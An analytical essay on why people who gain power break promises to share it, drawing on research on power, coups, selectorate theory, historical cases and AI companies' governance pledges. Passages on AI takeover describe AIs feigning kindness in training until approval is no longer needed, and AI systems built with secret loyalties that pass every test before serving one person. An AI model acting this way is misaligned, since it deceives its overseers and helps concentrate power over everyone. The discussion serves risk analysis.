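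*Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) combined 92 studies of exercise, with 47,548 participants, and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and doing so. Intentions therefore explain about 17% of the variation in exercise. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of swine flu vaccination in Hong Kong, cites the psychologist Paschal Sheeran's estimate that about 47% of people who intend to act fail to do so.

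Part of the correlation between intentions and behaviour may arise because people who already exercise also intend to. Experiments that change people's intentions avoid this problem. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report that a medium-to-large change in intentions produces only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. So persuading a politician to make a sincere promise may affect his conduct less than his intentions.

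Intentions predict behavior better when they are stable. In seven studies of physical activity, the correlation between intentions and behavior was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed the same over time, but 0.27 among those whose intentions changed. Someone who seeks power may need decades to get it, which leaves plenty of time for their intentions to change.

These figures don't measure how often people misuse power. People often skip the gym because they are tired or forget, whereas a ruler has to cancel an election deliberately. But the ruler also faces a stronger temptation. The research shows only that sincerity is weak evidence about future conduct, even when people gain little by breaking their word.

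### Who wins

Even if most people would use power well, those who get it may not be typical. Suppose one candidate in ten is ruthless, and that ruthless candidates are three times as likely as others to get through each round of a contest because they are willing to lie and threaten. After one round, 25% of the remaining candidates are ruthless. The figure rises to 50% after two rounds and 75% after three, even though nobody's character has changed.

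Real contests may favour the ruthless much less than this. In 2019, Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined many studies and found that people with psychopathic traits were only slightly more likely to become leaders. Most of those leaders worked in ordinary organisations, where colleagues and courts can punish bad conduct. Ruthless people should have a larger advantage where a candidate can win only by breaking the law.

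In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson (2025) considers the most extreme case, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize control of the world, and compares it with AI systems seizing control themselves. He first compares a typical AI system with a typical person, and expects the AI to come closer to human moral standards. The AI systems of early 2025 seemed to him kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness, and so does ordinary life, whereas developers can choose what an AI learns from and monitor its behaviour far more closely than anyone can monitor a child's.

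But a typical AI would not seize power, and neither would a typical person, so Davidson asks what we can infer about the values of those who do. We know fairly well how much people's values vary, but the values of future AI systems are much harder to predict, so the worst AI might be much worse than the worst person. Suppose that, on a scale where higher is better, human values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those with values below −2 seize power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6, even though AIs overall have better values on average.

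Davidson then questions this view, arguing that whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate goals than on whether they respect laws, property and other people's freedom. Someone with excellent goals but no such respect might take over to achieve them. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept human correction, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

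He thinks the evidence about humans is damning. The people most willing to seize the world are likely to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some would take revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He allows that many rulers are cruel because cruelty helps them keep power, so a completely secure ruler might behave better. Overall, he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he calls the note rough and has limited confidence in its conclusions. He also expects developers to train future systems mostly on automated tasks such as programming. This could teach the systems to value productivity more than kindness, and they might then waste much of the future.

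Readers made several objections when Davidson posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong. One was that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a very capable AI's goals. If the AI understands that its developers reward kindness, it will act kindly whatever its goals are, until it no longer needs their approval. Another reader pointed out that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, and doubted that humans would recognise the goals of more advanced ones.

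A third objection was that almost no one wants humanity to go extinct, since most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if only their fear or admiration. Someone replied that every conqueror so far has needed other people's help, so we don't know how one who didn't need it would act. A dictator who could build more amusing companions might replace everyone else.

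Readers also disagreed about whether tyrants would care what happens in distant galaxies. One thought that human tyrants rarely would, so most of the universe might turn out well. Another answered that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would claim every galaxy for its energy. The question matters a great deal to someone with linear values, for whom almost everything at stake is far away.

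The main disagreement is about how hard it is to give an AI the values its developers intend. An AI that takes over may still have decent goals if this is fairly easy, but if it is very hard, AIs will probably have bad goals whether or not they take over, and a human dictator looks better by comparison. Davidson's argument about people doesn't depend on the answer. Even if human rule would be better than AI rule, a person who seizes control of the world is still likely to be worse than average.

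The same reasoning is weaker for someone who wins a fair election, because honest candidates can win those too. It still applies to the donor's own ambitions, even if she thinks she knows her motives without inferring them from her willingness to seek power. Research on self-prediction suggests that she knows them less well than she thinks, so if she finds herself planning to break the law for everyone's good, she should take that as evidence against her judgement.

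### Experiments on holding power

To find out whether power changes people, researchers have to give it to them at random. Otherwise they can't tell its effects from the traits that helped people get it. In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students each manage fictional workers, whose output followed a script, in a simulated company. Half the students could raise or cut the workers' pay or transfer them, while the others could only persuade them.

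According to MacLellan's (2013) summary of the results in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, managers with powers relied on persuasion in only 16% of their 198 attempts to influence workers. The others used persuasion every time, but they had no alternative. More tellingly, managers with powers rated their workers lower, although the workers in both groups followed the same script. Managers without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute workers' effort to the workers' own motivation, and 79% of them were keen to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 35% of managers with powers.

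These results suggest a way power could damage someone's judgement without making them greedier. A manager who controls people's pay can't easily tell who would have worked hard anyway, so he may come to think that nobody would. But with 14 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one over coffee about one time in 20.

MacLellan asked several specialists, and none knew of a published replication of Kipnis's 1972 study. His own pilot study had seven participants, too few to count for or against Kipnis. They threatened punishment in two of 28 attempts, and he suggested that threats were rare because ideas about good management had changed since 1972. But he counted only threats as uses of power, and every participant with powers had offered a raise.

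Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) tested whether power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. In one experiment, 57 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them, then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. About 33% of those who recalled having power drew the E so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. In further experiments, people who recalled having power were worse at reading emotions in faces and more likely to forget that others lacked information they themselves had.

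In 2016, the Many Labs 3 project repeated the forehead experiment with roughly 3,000 people, mostly students at 20 universities, and found almost no difference between the groups. The experiment is therefore no longer good evidence that power affects perspective-taking. The replication doesn't rule out an effect, though, because remembering an episode of power is very different from having it.

An earlier set of experiments pointed the other way. Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, gave participants powerful or powerless roles in an email exchange, such as professor or student. Those in powerful roles were better at distinguishing between the individuals they dealt with. This advantage could disappear when a task made them feel responsible to an organisation rather than to those individuals.

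### Does power reveal character or change it?

The psychologist Dacher Keltner's theory could explain some of these differences. Powerful people can get what they want more easily and have less to fear from others, so they pay more attention to rewards and act more readily on their impulses. People without power pay more attention to threats and hold back. Power therefore reduces inhibition, and its effects depend on what someone was inhibiting, so a greedy person will take more but a shy and generous one might give more.

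Some experiments fit this. In one by Serena Chen and colleagues, which MacLellan describes, participants divided work between themselves and absent people. Those who saw relationships mainly as exchanges used their power to give the absent people more of the work, while those who felt responsible for others' needs took on more themselves.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, found that feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. Moral identity is how central traits such as fairness and compassion are to someone's view of themselves. The pattern appeared in both a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. In the experiment, students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day, then each took up to ten points from a shared pool. Those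 who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. After writing about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5.

If this is right, the donor can reduce the danger by choosing people of good character, as the proposal to empower responsible actors requires. But the experiment used the same kind of memory exercise that failed to reproduce Galinsky's E result, and it gave nobody real power over anyone.

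Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) gave participants real power over money in versions of the *dictator game*, in which one person decides how to divide a sum and the others must accept the decision. Leaders could benefit the whole group, or earn more themselves by choosing options that left the group worse off in total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense when they had more followers or a wider choice of options. A second study followed 240 participants through repeated decisions. Those who scored higher on honesty beforehand behaved better at first, but over time power corrupted them too.

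The first study might show only that selfish people take more when they can, not that power changes their character. The second is harder to explain that way, because the honest leaders' behaviour got worse. It also gives the donor less reason to rely on good character than the research on moral identity does. It deserves more weight on this point because its leaders made real decisions about money. However, I know of no experiment in which anyone held power for years.

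Evidence from workplaces is also mixed. The LSE describes a field experiment in which 108 managers did an exercise meant to make them feel powerful on five of ten workdays. They reported treating people worse on those days, but also thought that others were ruder to them, and the effect was weaker in more agreeable managers. *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not* (Cislak, Cichocka and colleagues, 2018) separates power over others from control over one's own life. People with more power over others tended to be more aggressive and exploitative, while those with more personal control tended to be less so. These were correlations, so the explanation may be that aggressive people seek power over others.

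Sturm and Antonakis (2014) conclude in their review, *Interpersonal Power*, that power usually makes people feel entitled, but that its consequences are not predictably negative. Later replications have weakened the evidence that brief reminders of power affect people, though experiments with real money still give some reason to worry about power's effects. None of this supports the claim that power corrupts everyone.

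The donor has reason to be cautious even without a general law about how power changes people, because her advantage over others is small. If power cut her chance of acting on the correct view from 30% to 15%, taking another tenth of the world's resources from people with a 20% chance would lower the expected value of the future by half a percentage point. This would happen even though her intentions were good and her original estimate was correct.

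### What billionaires do with their money

Billionaires give away a small share of what they could give without reducing their wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. A 5% return after inflation would give them $800 billion a year, and they donate about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. *Convergence and Compromise* uses these figures to test the idea that people would spend most of a vast fortune on altruistic causes because they want only so much comfort.

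Both figures are rough. The $800 billion is based on an assumed rate of return, not on measured income. To estimate the giving, Forethought starts with the $190 billion that people worth over $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so if they gave in proportion to their wealth, they gave just under $50 billion.

The comparison shows that great wealth has not so far led billionaires as a group to give away most of their income each year. But they probably reinvest most of the rest rather than spend it on themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse think philanthropy could be 20% to 50% of what billionaires actually spend, which would put their total spending, including gifts, at only $100 billion to $250 billion.

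Some of the reinvested money may go to good causes later. At a 5% return, a billion dollars grows to about $4.3 billion in 30 years, so a patient altruist might give almost nothing for decades. But she might also never give it, and we can't tell from the annual figures which billionaires can be trusted to give later. Anyone who plans to gain power first and use it well afterwards is asking for the same kind of trust.

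The figures also don't show whether wealth makes people less generous. People who give their money away early are less likely to become billionaires, so selection could explain a low rate of giving even if wealth changed nobody. To distinguish selection from an effect of wealth, we would need to follow people before and after they became rich and compare them with similar people who did not. An average also hides large differences between individuals, and it doesn't measure how much good the gifts do. For the donor, the figures are mainly a reason not to assume that people who already have everything they want will use their remaining money to help everyone else.

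## Why promises to share power are broken

The donor's ally who promised to share control and then shared nothing may have been lying, or power may have changed him. He could also have meant what he said and kept the same values, but broken his word because he no longer needed the support of other people, as he had when he made the promise.

### A promise in two stages

Suppose the ally can't win office without the help of a smaller party. In the first stage, he promises the party a share of power, and it decides whether to back him. In the second, he holds office and decides whether to share. Each side scores the outcomes from 0 to 100 by how good it expects the resulting policies to be:

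| Outcome | Ally | Smaller party |
|---|---|---|
| The party refuses and the present government stays | 20 | 30 |
| The party backs him and he shares power | 70 | 60 |
| The party backs him and he rules alone | 100 | 10 |

Once the ally is in office, ruling alone is worth 30 more to him than sharing power. This may be true even if he wants nothing for himself, because he may believe that the smaller party's policies would do harm. If the party expects him to rule alone, it refuses to back him, and the two sides get 20 and 30 when they could have had 70 and 60. Economists call this a *commitment problem*. The ally would be better off if he were unable to break his promise.

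With these scores, the party should back him if it thinks he is at least 40% likely to share power, so even a sensible party will sometimes back a man who doesn't share it.

His conscience may make him keep his promise if breaking it seems to him at least as bad as losing 30 points. That is less likely if his values are fussy. Suppose he thinks a shared future would be worth only 1 out of 100. Breaking his promise would then have to seem as bad as losing 99 points, and he might sincerely think it wrong to give up almost everything good to keep a promise to a few politicians. Strong moral convictions can therefore make a person's promises less reliable.

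In business, people who don't trust each other can sign a contract and go to court if someone breaks it. Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that people who hold political power can't bind themselves this way, because no outside agency is strong enough to enforce the agreement against them.

### Dangerous rivals and expectant supporters

Sharing power can also be dangerous. If there is a 40% chance that the smaller party will use its share to remove the ally from power and undo all his work, sharing is worth only 42 to him. He would then rather rule alone, even with a 60% chance of success and nothing if he failed.

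Leaders have good reason to think about what will happen to them after they lose office. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that how leaders lose office significantly affects their later fate. Omondi (2025), in *Why many ex-African presidents live in fear*, reports that a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo sentenced former president Joseph Kabila to death in September 2025 for alleged treason and war crimes. Kabila denies the charges, and neither he nor a lawyer for him was in court.

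A ruler's own conduct can make it more dangerous for him to leave office. In a model by the economist Kaushik Basu, described by Oxford University Press (2024), a leader does not want to risk his unfinished work in an election, so he intimidates opponents and silences the press. This helps him for a while, but it also gives his successors more reason to prosecute him. Beyond a certain point, no amount of good conduct will make it safe for him to leave. This can happen without any change in his aims, because each abuse gives him a reason to commit another.

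His supporters may not let him share power either. *Selectorate theory*, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed with three colleagues, distinguishes between the *selectorate*, everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition*, the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. The coalition may be millions of voters in a democracy, or a few generals and officials in a dictatorship. A leader with $100 million could give ten generals $10 million each, but could give a million voters only $100 each, and they would probably get more from a hospital.

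Suppose the ally has a hundred senior posts to fill. Sixty people helped him win and each expects a post, but he has promised half the posts to the parties he defeated. If he keeps that promise, at least ten of his supporters go without, and a rival can offer them posts. In the version of the theory in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008), the leader falls if even one member of the winning coalition defects. An ally who wants to share power may be unable to do so and stay in office.

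Supporters also face a commitment problem. A challenger can promise them anything, but once in office he can replace them with people he prefers. If he needs 10 supporters and can choose them from 1,000 people, someone who helps him take power has about a 1% chance of a lasting place in his circle, compared with 50% if he needs 500. This keeps a dictator's supporters loyal, because they have little reason to believe anyone who offers them more.

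The same reasoning applies to revolutionaries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that revolutionaries always promise democracy, "not necessarily truthfully", and that once in power they want to stay in office like any other leader. The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that many members of a dictator's inner circle have power of their own, through seniority or ability, and would keep it if he fell. Such people can hold a leader to his promises more easily than the theory suggests.

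### What coup leaders do next

After a successful coup, the leaders have to decide whether to keep power or hold elections. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) uses data on more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001. During the Cold War, most successful coup leaders kept power, but after 1990, 74% of successful coups led to competitive elections within five years. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2014), the published version, reports the same reversal, with 1991 as the dividing line.

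They explain it with a two-stage model much like the ally's. A plotter values complete control at 1 and losing everything at 0. After a successful coup, he keeps power if his chance of surviving without elections is greater than the value he places on the policies voters would choose. His earlier promises don't affect this comparison. Before the coup, he multiplies the value of the better of these two options by his chance of seizing power, and attempts the coup if the result exceeds the value he places on current policy.

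For example, suppose two plotters each have a 70% chance of seizing power, and both value the voters' choice at 0.6. One values current policy at 0.30 and the other at 0.45.

| Chance of surviving without elections | Value of attempting a coup | Plotter who values current policy at 0.30 | Plotter who values it at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.56 | Seizes power and keeps it | Seizes power and keeps it |
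| 50% | 0.42 | Seizes power, then holds elections | Does not attempt a coup |

Making it harder to rule without elections therefore leads some plotters to hand over power after a coup and deters others from attempting one. Goemans and Marinov found fewer coups after the Cold War. Some of those who would have kept power were no longer attempting coups, so the higher rate of elections after coups does not mean that coup leaders had become more honest.

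Ruling without elections became harder in the 1990s, when the European Union, and later the United States, began to withhold aid from new regimes that did not quickly schedule elections (Goemans 2014, *A coup for democracy?*). The Soviet Union had collapsed, so coup leaders had no other source of money to pay their troops. After the Cold War, the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold elections after coups. Goemans and Marinov found no such relationship for the years 1960 to 1990.

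By contrast, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that rulers with income from aid or oil tend to answer the threat of revolution with more repression. Such rulers can pay their supporters without taxing a productive population. Both findings can hold if the effect of aid depends on whether donors attach conditions. Unconditional aid frees a ruler from depending on his own people, but if the aid will stop when he cancels elections, he has to answer to the donors.

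Conditions on aid may not explain the whole reversal, because many other things changed when the Cold War ended, including what people around the world expected of governments. More recent coups are a further test, because some military rulers have found other backers. Mali's army gave up power through elections after a coup in 1991, but the rulers who took over in a 2020 coup did not. Koné and Zahar describe in *Engaging with Sahelian Transitions* how Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger broke with the regional bloc ECOWAS, which had imposed sanctions on them, and moved closer to Russia, China, Iran and Turkey. In 2025, all three extended their military leaders' mandates without elections.

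These rulers began with a good deal of public support, most of it conditional. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) cites surveys in which 66% of Africans reject military rule, but 54% would accept a takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Most of those who would accept one want the soldiers to hand power back afterwards. The soldiers need public approval most in the first weeks. Later they can ban protests and parties, which leaves the public no way to withdraw its support.

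Coup leaders can also hold elections and keep power. After Gabon's coup, its leader appointed loyalists to oversee the drafting of a new constitution, left the army and won the presidency with more than 90% of the vote. Research by Marianne Dahl and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, cited by Yekple and Mitkov, found that coups lead to democracy mainly when large popular movements accompany them. Coup leaders therefore have to be pressured to give up power, and that pressure can come from popular movements as well as foreign donors.

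### Lenin and Washington

In August and September 1917, weeks before the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, Lenin wrote most of *The State and Revolution*. He expected the workers' state to start withering away as soon as it was set up. Workers would elect all officials, pay them an ordinary wage and be able to dismiss them at any time. Armed citizens would replace the standing army, and everyone would take a turn at administration so that nobody could become a bureaucrat.

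The Bolsheviks had also called for an elected Constituent Assembly. They won about a quarter of the vote that November, well behind the Socialist Revolutionaries, and dissolved the assembly in January 1918 after a single sitting. By then they had a political police force. During the civil war, they brought back conscription and recruited thousands of the tsar's former officers.

The Bolsheviks' defenders can point out that several armies were trying to destroy the party, foreign governments had sent troops, and a defeated Bolshevik could expect to be shot. But the party tightened its control further after it had beaten the main opposing armies. In March 1921, sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, who had been among the party's strongest supporters in 1917, demanded free elections to the soviets, the workers' councils in whose name the party ruled. The Red Army crushed the sailors' revolt,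 and in the same month the party banned organised factions among its members.

Lenin may well have believed what he wrote, but he had set no date for the state to wither away. It was to happen once the workers had overcome their enemies' resistance, and the party's leaders decided whether they had. By the mid-1920s, the leaders were filling thousands of state posts from lists of approved candidates, so the officials who kept them in power would have lost their jobs if the state had disappeared. In 1930, Stalin told a party congress that the way to prepare for the withering away of the state was to make it as strong as possible.

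George Washington kept a similar promise. When he took command of the American army in 1775, he told New York's provincial congress that he and his officers were still citizens and would gladly return to private life once they had secured American liberty. In December 1783, a month after the British left New York, he gave his commission back to Congress and went home to his plantation.

George Washington had far less to gain by keeping power than the Bolsheviks did. Most of his soldiers had already gone home, leaving only a few hundred. Congress could not levy taxes, so controlling it would have brought him little money, and the thirteen states had their own legislatures and militias. He could also retire safely, since he was rich and popular and no rival wanted to imprison him. And he broadly agreed with the people who would govern after him.

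These constraints don't explain everything Washington did. In March 1783, while the army was still together, unpaid officers at Newburgh circulated a call to defy Congress, and he persuaded them to drop it. He might not have succeeded as a dictator even then, but other generals have tried with worse odds. He gave up power again in 1797, after two terms as president, when no law limited him to two. So his character probably mattered, though giving up power was easier for him than it would have been for Lenin.

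### OpenAI's founding promises

People have also founded organisations to keep a powerful technology in responsible hands. OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit company that would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and share any patents with the world.

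In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made more specific promises. It said that its primary duty was to humanity and that it would avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. It also warned that it expected to need substantial resources and to publish less in future.

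OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control in 2019, saying it needed to invest billions of dollars in computers and staff. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit. In December 2024, it proposed that the non-profit give up control of the business in return for shares, because investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary equity. It withdrew that part of the plan in May 2025 and in October completed a different restructuring, which removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint the company's board.

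OpenAI says it can't pursue its mission without capital and that the new structure gives the Foundation far more money for good causes. Critics, including former employees who signed the open letter *Not For Private Gain*, argued that the original structure existed to stop investors' interests from outweighing the public's, and that the need for money was the pressure it was meant to resist.

Selectorate theory helps explain the change. In 2015, OpenAI mainly needed researchers who could have earned more elsewhere, and a public-spirited promise helped attract them. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later published, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, but that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced. A few years later, OpenAI also needed investors and a supplier of computing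 power, whose interests differed from the researchers'.

The non-profit had less control over OpenAI in practice than on paper, because its board could legally dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not run the company without its staff. When the board dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

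OpenAI did keep part of its promise, since the non-profit still appoints the board. It announced that decision after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based, who supervise charities in their states. They also secured conditions, including that directors put the mission ahead of shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions. No outsider oversaw the charter's promise to help a rival, and OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was close enough and shared its values.

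### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy set out the safeguards each level of AI capability would require, and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put a level's safeguards in place before reaching that level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

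Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

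This argument is serious, because a pause could leave the public less safe if the company that pauses has better safeguards than its rivals. But the pledge would also have mattered most when competition was fierce. A company with no close rivals would lose little by pausing, so it hardly needs to promise to do so. The pledge became harder to keep as rivals caught up, and Anthropic alone could decide whether to change it.

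In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, and ask why others should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. In its defence, Anthropic had always called the policy voluntary, and it announced the change openly rather than breaking the old rule in secret. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred a more flexible approach to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to be free when he heard the Sirens, and a safety commitment is likewise meant to hold when a company wants to drop it.

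Anthropic has kept other commitments. In May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached a more dangerous level, it applied the stricter safeguards its policy required for that level. GovAI notes that procedural commitments, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, remained in every version up to 2.2. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, through published plans, risk reports and external reviews of some of those reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps these elements. Such commitments are easier to keep than a promise to pause, because a company can publish a report without falling behind its rivals.

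### Making promises harder to break

People who know they will be tempted to break a promise can make it harder to break, for example by dividing control before the promise falls due. In seventeenth-century England, lenders were wary of the Crown because nobody could make the king repay. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled spending, the king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and any later monarch knew they could be deposed, as two kings had been within living memory. Because the Crown had less power to cheat its lenders, it could borrow much more. According to Douglass North and Barry Weingast, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to about £17 million in 1697.

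The ally could do something similar by giving the smaller party control of the police ministry or the courts before he takes office. If this reduced his chance of successfully ruling alone to 60%, trying to do so would be worth 60 to him, and he would prefer to share power for 70. He has to hand over control first, because a promise to do so later would be as easy to break as the original promise.

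Expiry dates help in a different way. A ruler whose power expires has to persuade others to renew it, rather than keeping it by doing nothing. In December 1776, with the British threatening Philadelphia, Congress gave Washington extraordinary powers for only six months. Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson's argument that every constitution should expire after 19 years. It also cites the satellite organisation Intelsat, whose founding countries began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

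An expiry date is useful only if the people in power can't extend it themselves. In Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, the regime set up a legislature, which then extended the military leader's mandate. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé pushed through a new constitution that reset his term limit, ran for a third term in 2020 and lost power in a coup the following year.

Outsiders such as aid donors and attorneys general can enforce a promise if they can withhold something that the person who made it can't get elsewhere. They can also make it more dangerous for rulers to leave office. In 1998, eight years after Augusto Pinochet gave up Chile's presidency, British police arrested him in London at a Spanish judge's request. Many people thought he deserved it, but other dictators may have concluded that retirement was unsafe. Niger's Salou Djibo, who took power in a coup in 2010, secured immunity for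 himself and his fellow plotters before holding elections. Immunity lets people escape punishment for real crimes, and a later government may withdraw it.

The hardest promises to enforce are those of a country that may soon be stronger than all the others. Forethought considers an agreement in which China would let only the United States develop superintelligence, in return for a share of the power and benefits and respect for China's sovereignty. It argues that the United States should want this because a guaranteed 80% of very large gains is better than an 80% chance of all of them. That is a good reason to sign, but once the United States had developed superintelligence, it would be choosing between 80% and everything. It might still share, because the last fifth of so much wealth would add little to its citizens' lives, but China would be relying on American goodwill.

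Partial solutions would have to leave other countries with something the leader still needs. Forethought points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and could have considerable bargaining power early on. They would lose it once the leading country could make the chips itself, so they would need to secure their share of power before then.

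### Rulers who need nobody

Most of these checks work because rulers need soldiers, officials and workers, but machines might one day replace them all. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people could use AI more capable than the best human experts to seize power. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could give its systems *secret loyalties*, so that they pass every test but later act for him, and build the same loyalty into the successors they help design. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or develop weapons.

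The group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, which selectorate theory calls the winning coalition, could shrink almost to nothing. Like oil, AI labour would also bring in money without depending on a healthy, educated and willing population. In the model of coups, a plotter with a 95% chance of surviving without elections would keep power unless he valued the voters' choice more than 95% as much as his own rule. Foreign donors could do little to change his mind.

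Anyone tempted to help with such a coup also faces a commitment problem. Forethought notes that the new ruler could later replace even his closest allies with AI systems. He might promise a general a share of power while he needed the general's troops, but he would have no reason to keep the promise once machines could replace them. So even people who care only about their own advantage have reason to refuse to help while he still needs them.

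Forethought recommends rules that prevent AI systems from helping with coups, independent audits to detect secret loyalties, and buying military systems from several suppliers so that no one person directs enough of them to take control. It wants these safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and thinks even powerful leaders should support them because none can be sure who would win. A determined leader might remove many of the safeguards, but a visible attempt would warn others while they could still resist.

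The same technology could make some promises easier to enforce. If the army's robots refused illegal orders, a president who lost an election could not use them to stay in power, even if he now wanted to. People would still have to trust whoever trained the robots and whoever could change the law. And if nobody could change the robots' instructions, a mistake in them might last indefinitely. An expiry date would limit the damage. Forethought suggests that a law could lapse after computers had done a certain amount of work, instead of on a calendar date.

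## When gaining influence is compatible with cooperation

The risk of broken promises is a good reason not to give anyone unchecked control, but people who avoid all influence will rarely change anything. The movements that Forethought cites as exceptions (abolitionism, women's suffrage and civil rights) all took power from people who wanted to keep it. If MacAskill's arguments implied that these movements were wrong, that would count against the arguments. The donor therefore needs a way to tell which kinds of influence she can seek.

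### How British abolitionists won

In 1787, twelve men founded a committee in London to end the slave trade. Nine of them were Quakers, who could not sit in Parliament because they refused to swear oaths, so they needed other people's help from the start. One of the other founders, Thomas Clarkson, went to the slaving ports, interviewed sailors, and brought back shackles and other equipment from the ships. The committee published his findings. In 1792, campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with nearly 400,000 names, and Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people had given up West Indian sugar.

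Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself, in most of the British Empire, in 1833. Before the 1832 election, campaigners asked candidates to pledge support for emancipation and told voters which ones had agreed. Enslaved people were also making slavery harder to maintain. Tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and the authorities executed more than 300.

The 1833 act ended the owners' power over about 800,000 people but let the owners keep their land and much of their wealth. Parliament paid them £20 million in compensation, or about £25 for each person freed. The freed people got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. Compensation made abolition much easier for the owners to accept, but it burdened taxpayers and the freed people.

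Behind a veil of ignorance, the owners should have accepted abolition without any payment. They made about 46,000 claims for compensation. If each claim represents one owner, someone with an equal chance of being any owner or any enslaved person had a 95% chance of being enslaved. That person would keep slavery only if it was worth more than 17 times as much to an owner as freedom was to an enslaved person. Maximin also favors abolition. But the veil has to include the enslaved, and many defenders of slavery denied that enslaved people counted equally, so abolitionists first had to persuade people that they did.

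British abolitionists were not always open about their aims. In 1806, the lawyer James Stephen devised a bill to stop British traders supplying slaves to the colonies of France and its allies. Its supporters presented it as a war measure and said little about their main purpose, which was to end a large part of the British slave trade. The tactic worked, but it denied their opponents a chance to contest that purpose. A year later, the abolitionists argued openly for a general ban, and the House of Commons backed it by 283 votes to 16.

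### Six features of acceptable influence

The abolitionists' methods were mostly acceptable for reasons that don't depend on their being right about slavery. People could refuse to sign a petition and could check much of what Clarkson reported. Voters could remove the politicians who supported him. The campaign also gave power to the people it freed and little to its own leaders.

These reasons suggest six features to look for, which the table applies to four ways of gaining influence:

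| | Public argument | Electing allies | Covertly placing allies in key posts | Seizing control in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of those affected | Listeners can ignore it | Losers accept the rules | None | None |
| Honesty | Needed to keep trust | Campaigns may mislead | Depends on concealment | Often exaggerates the danger |
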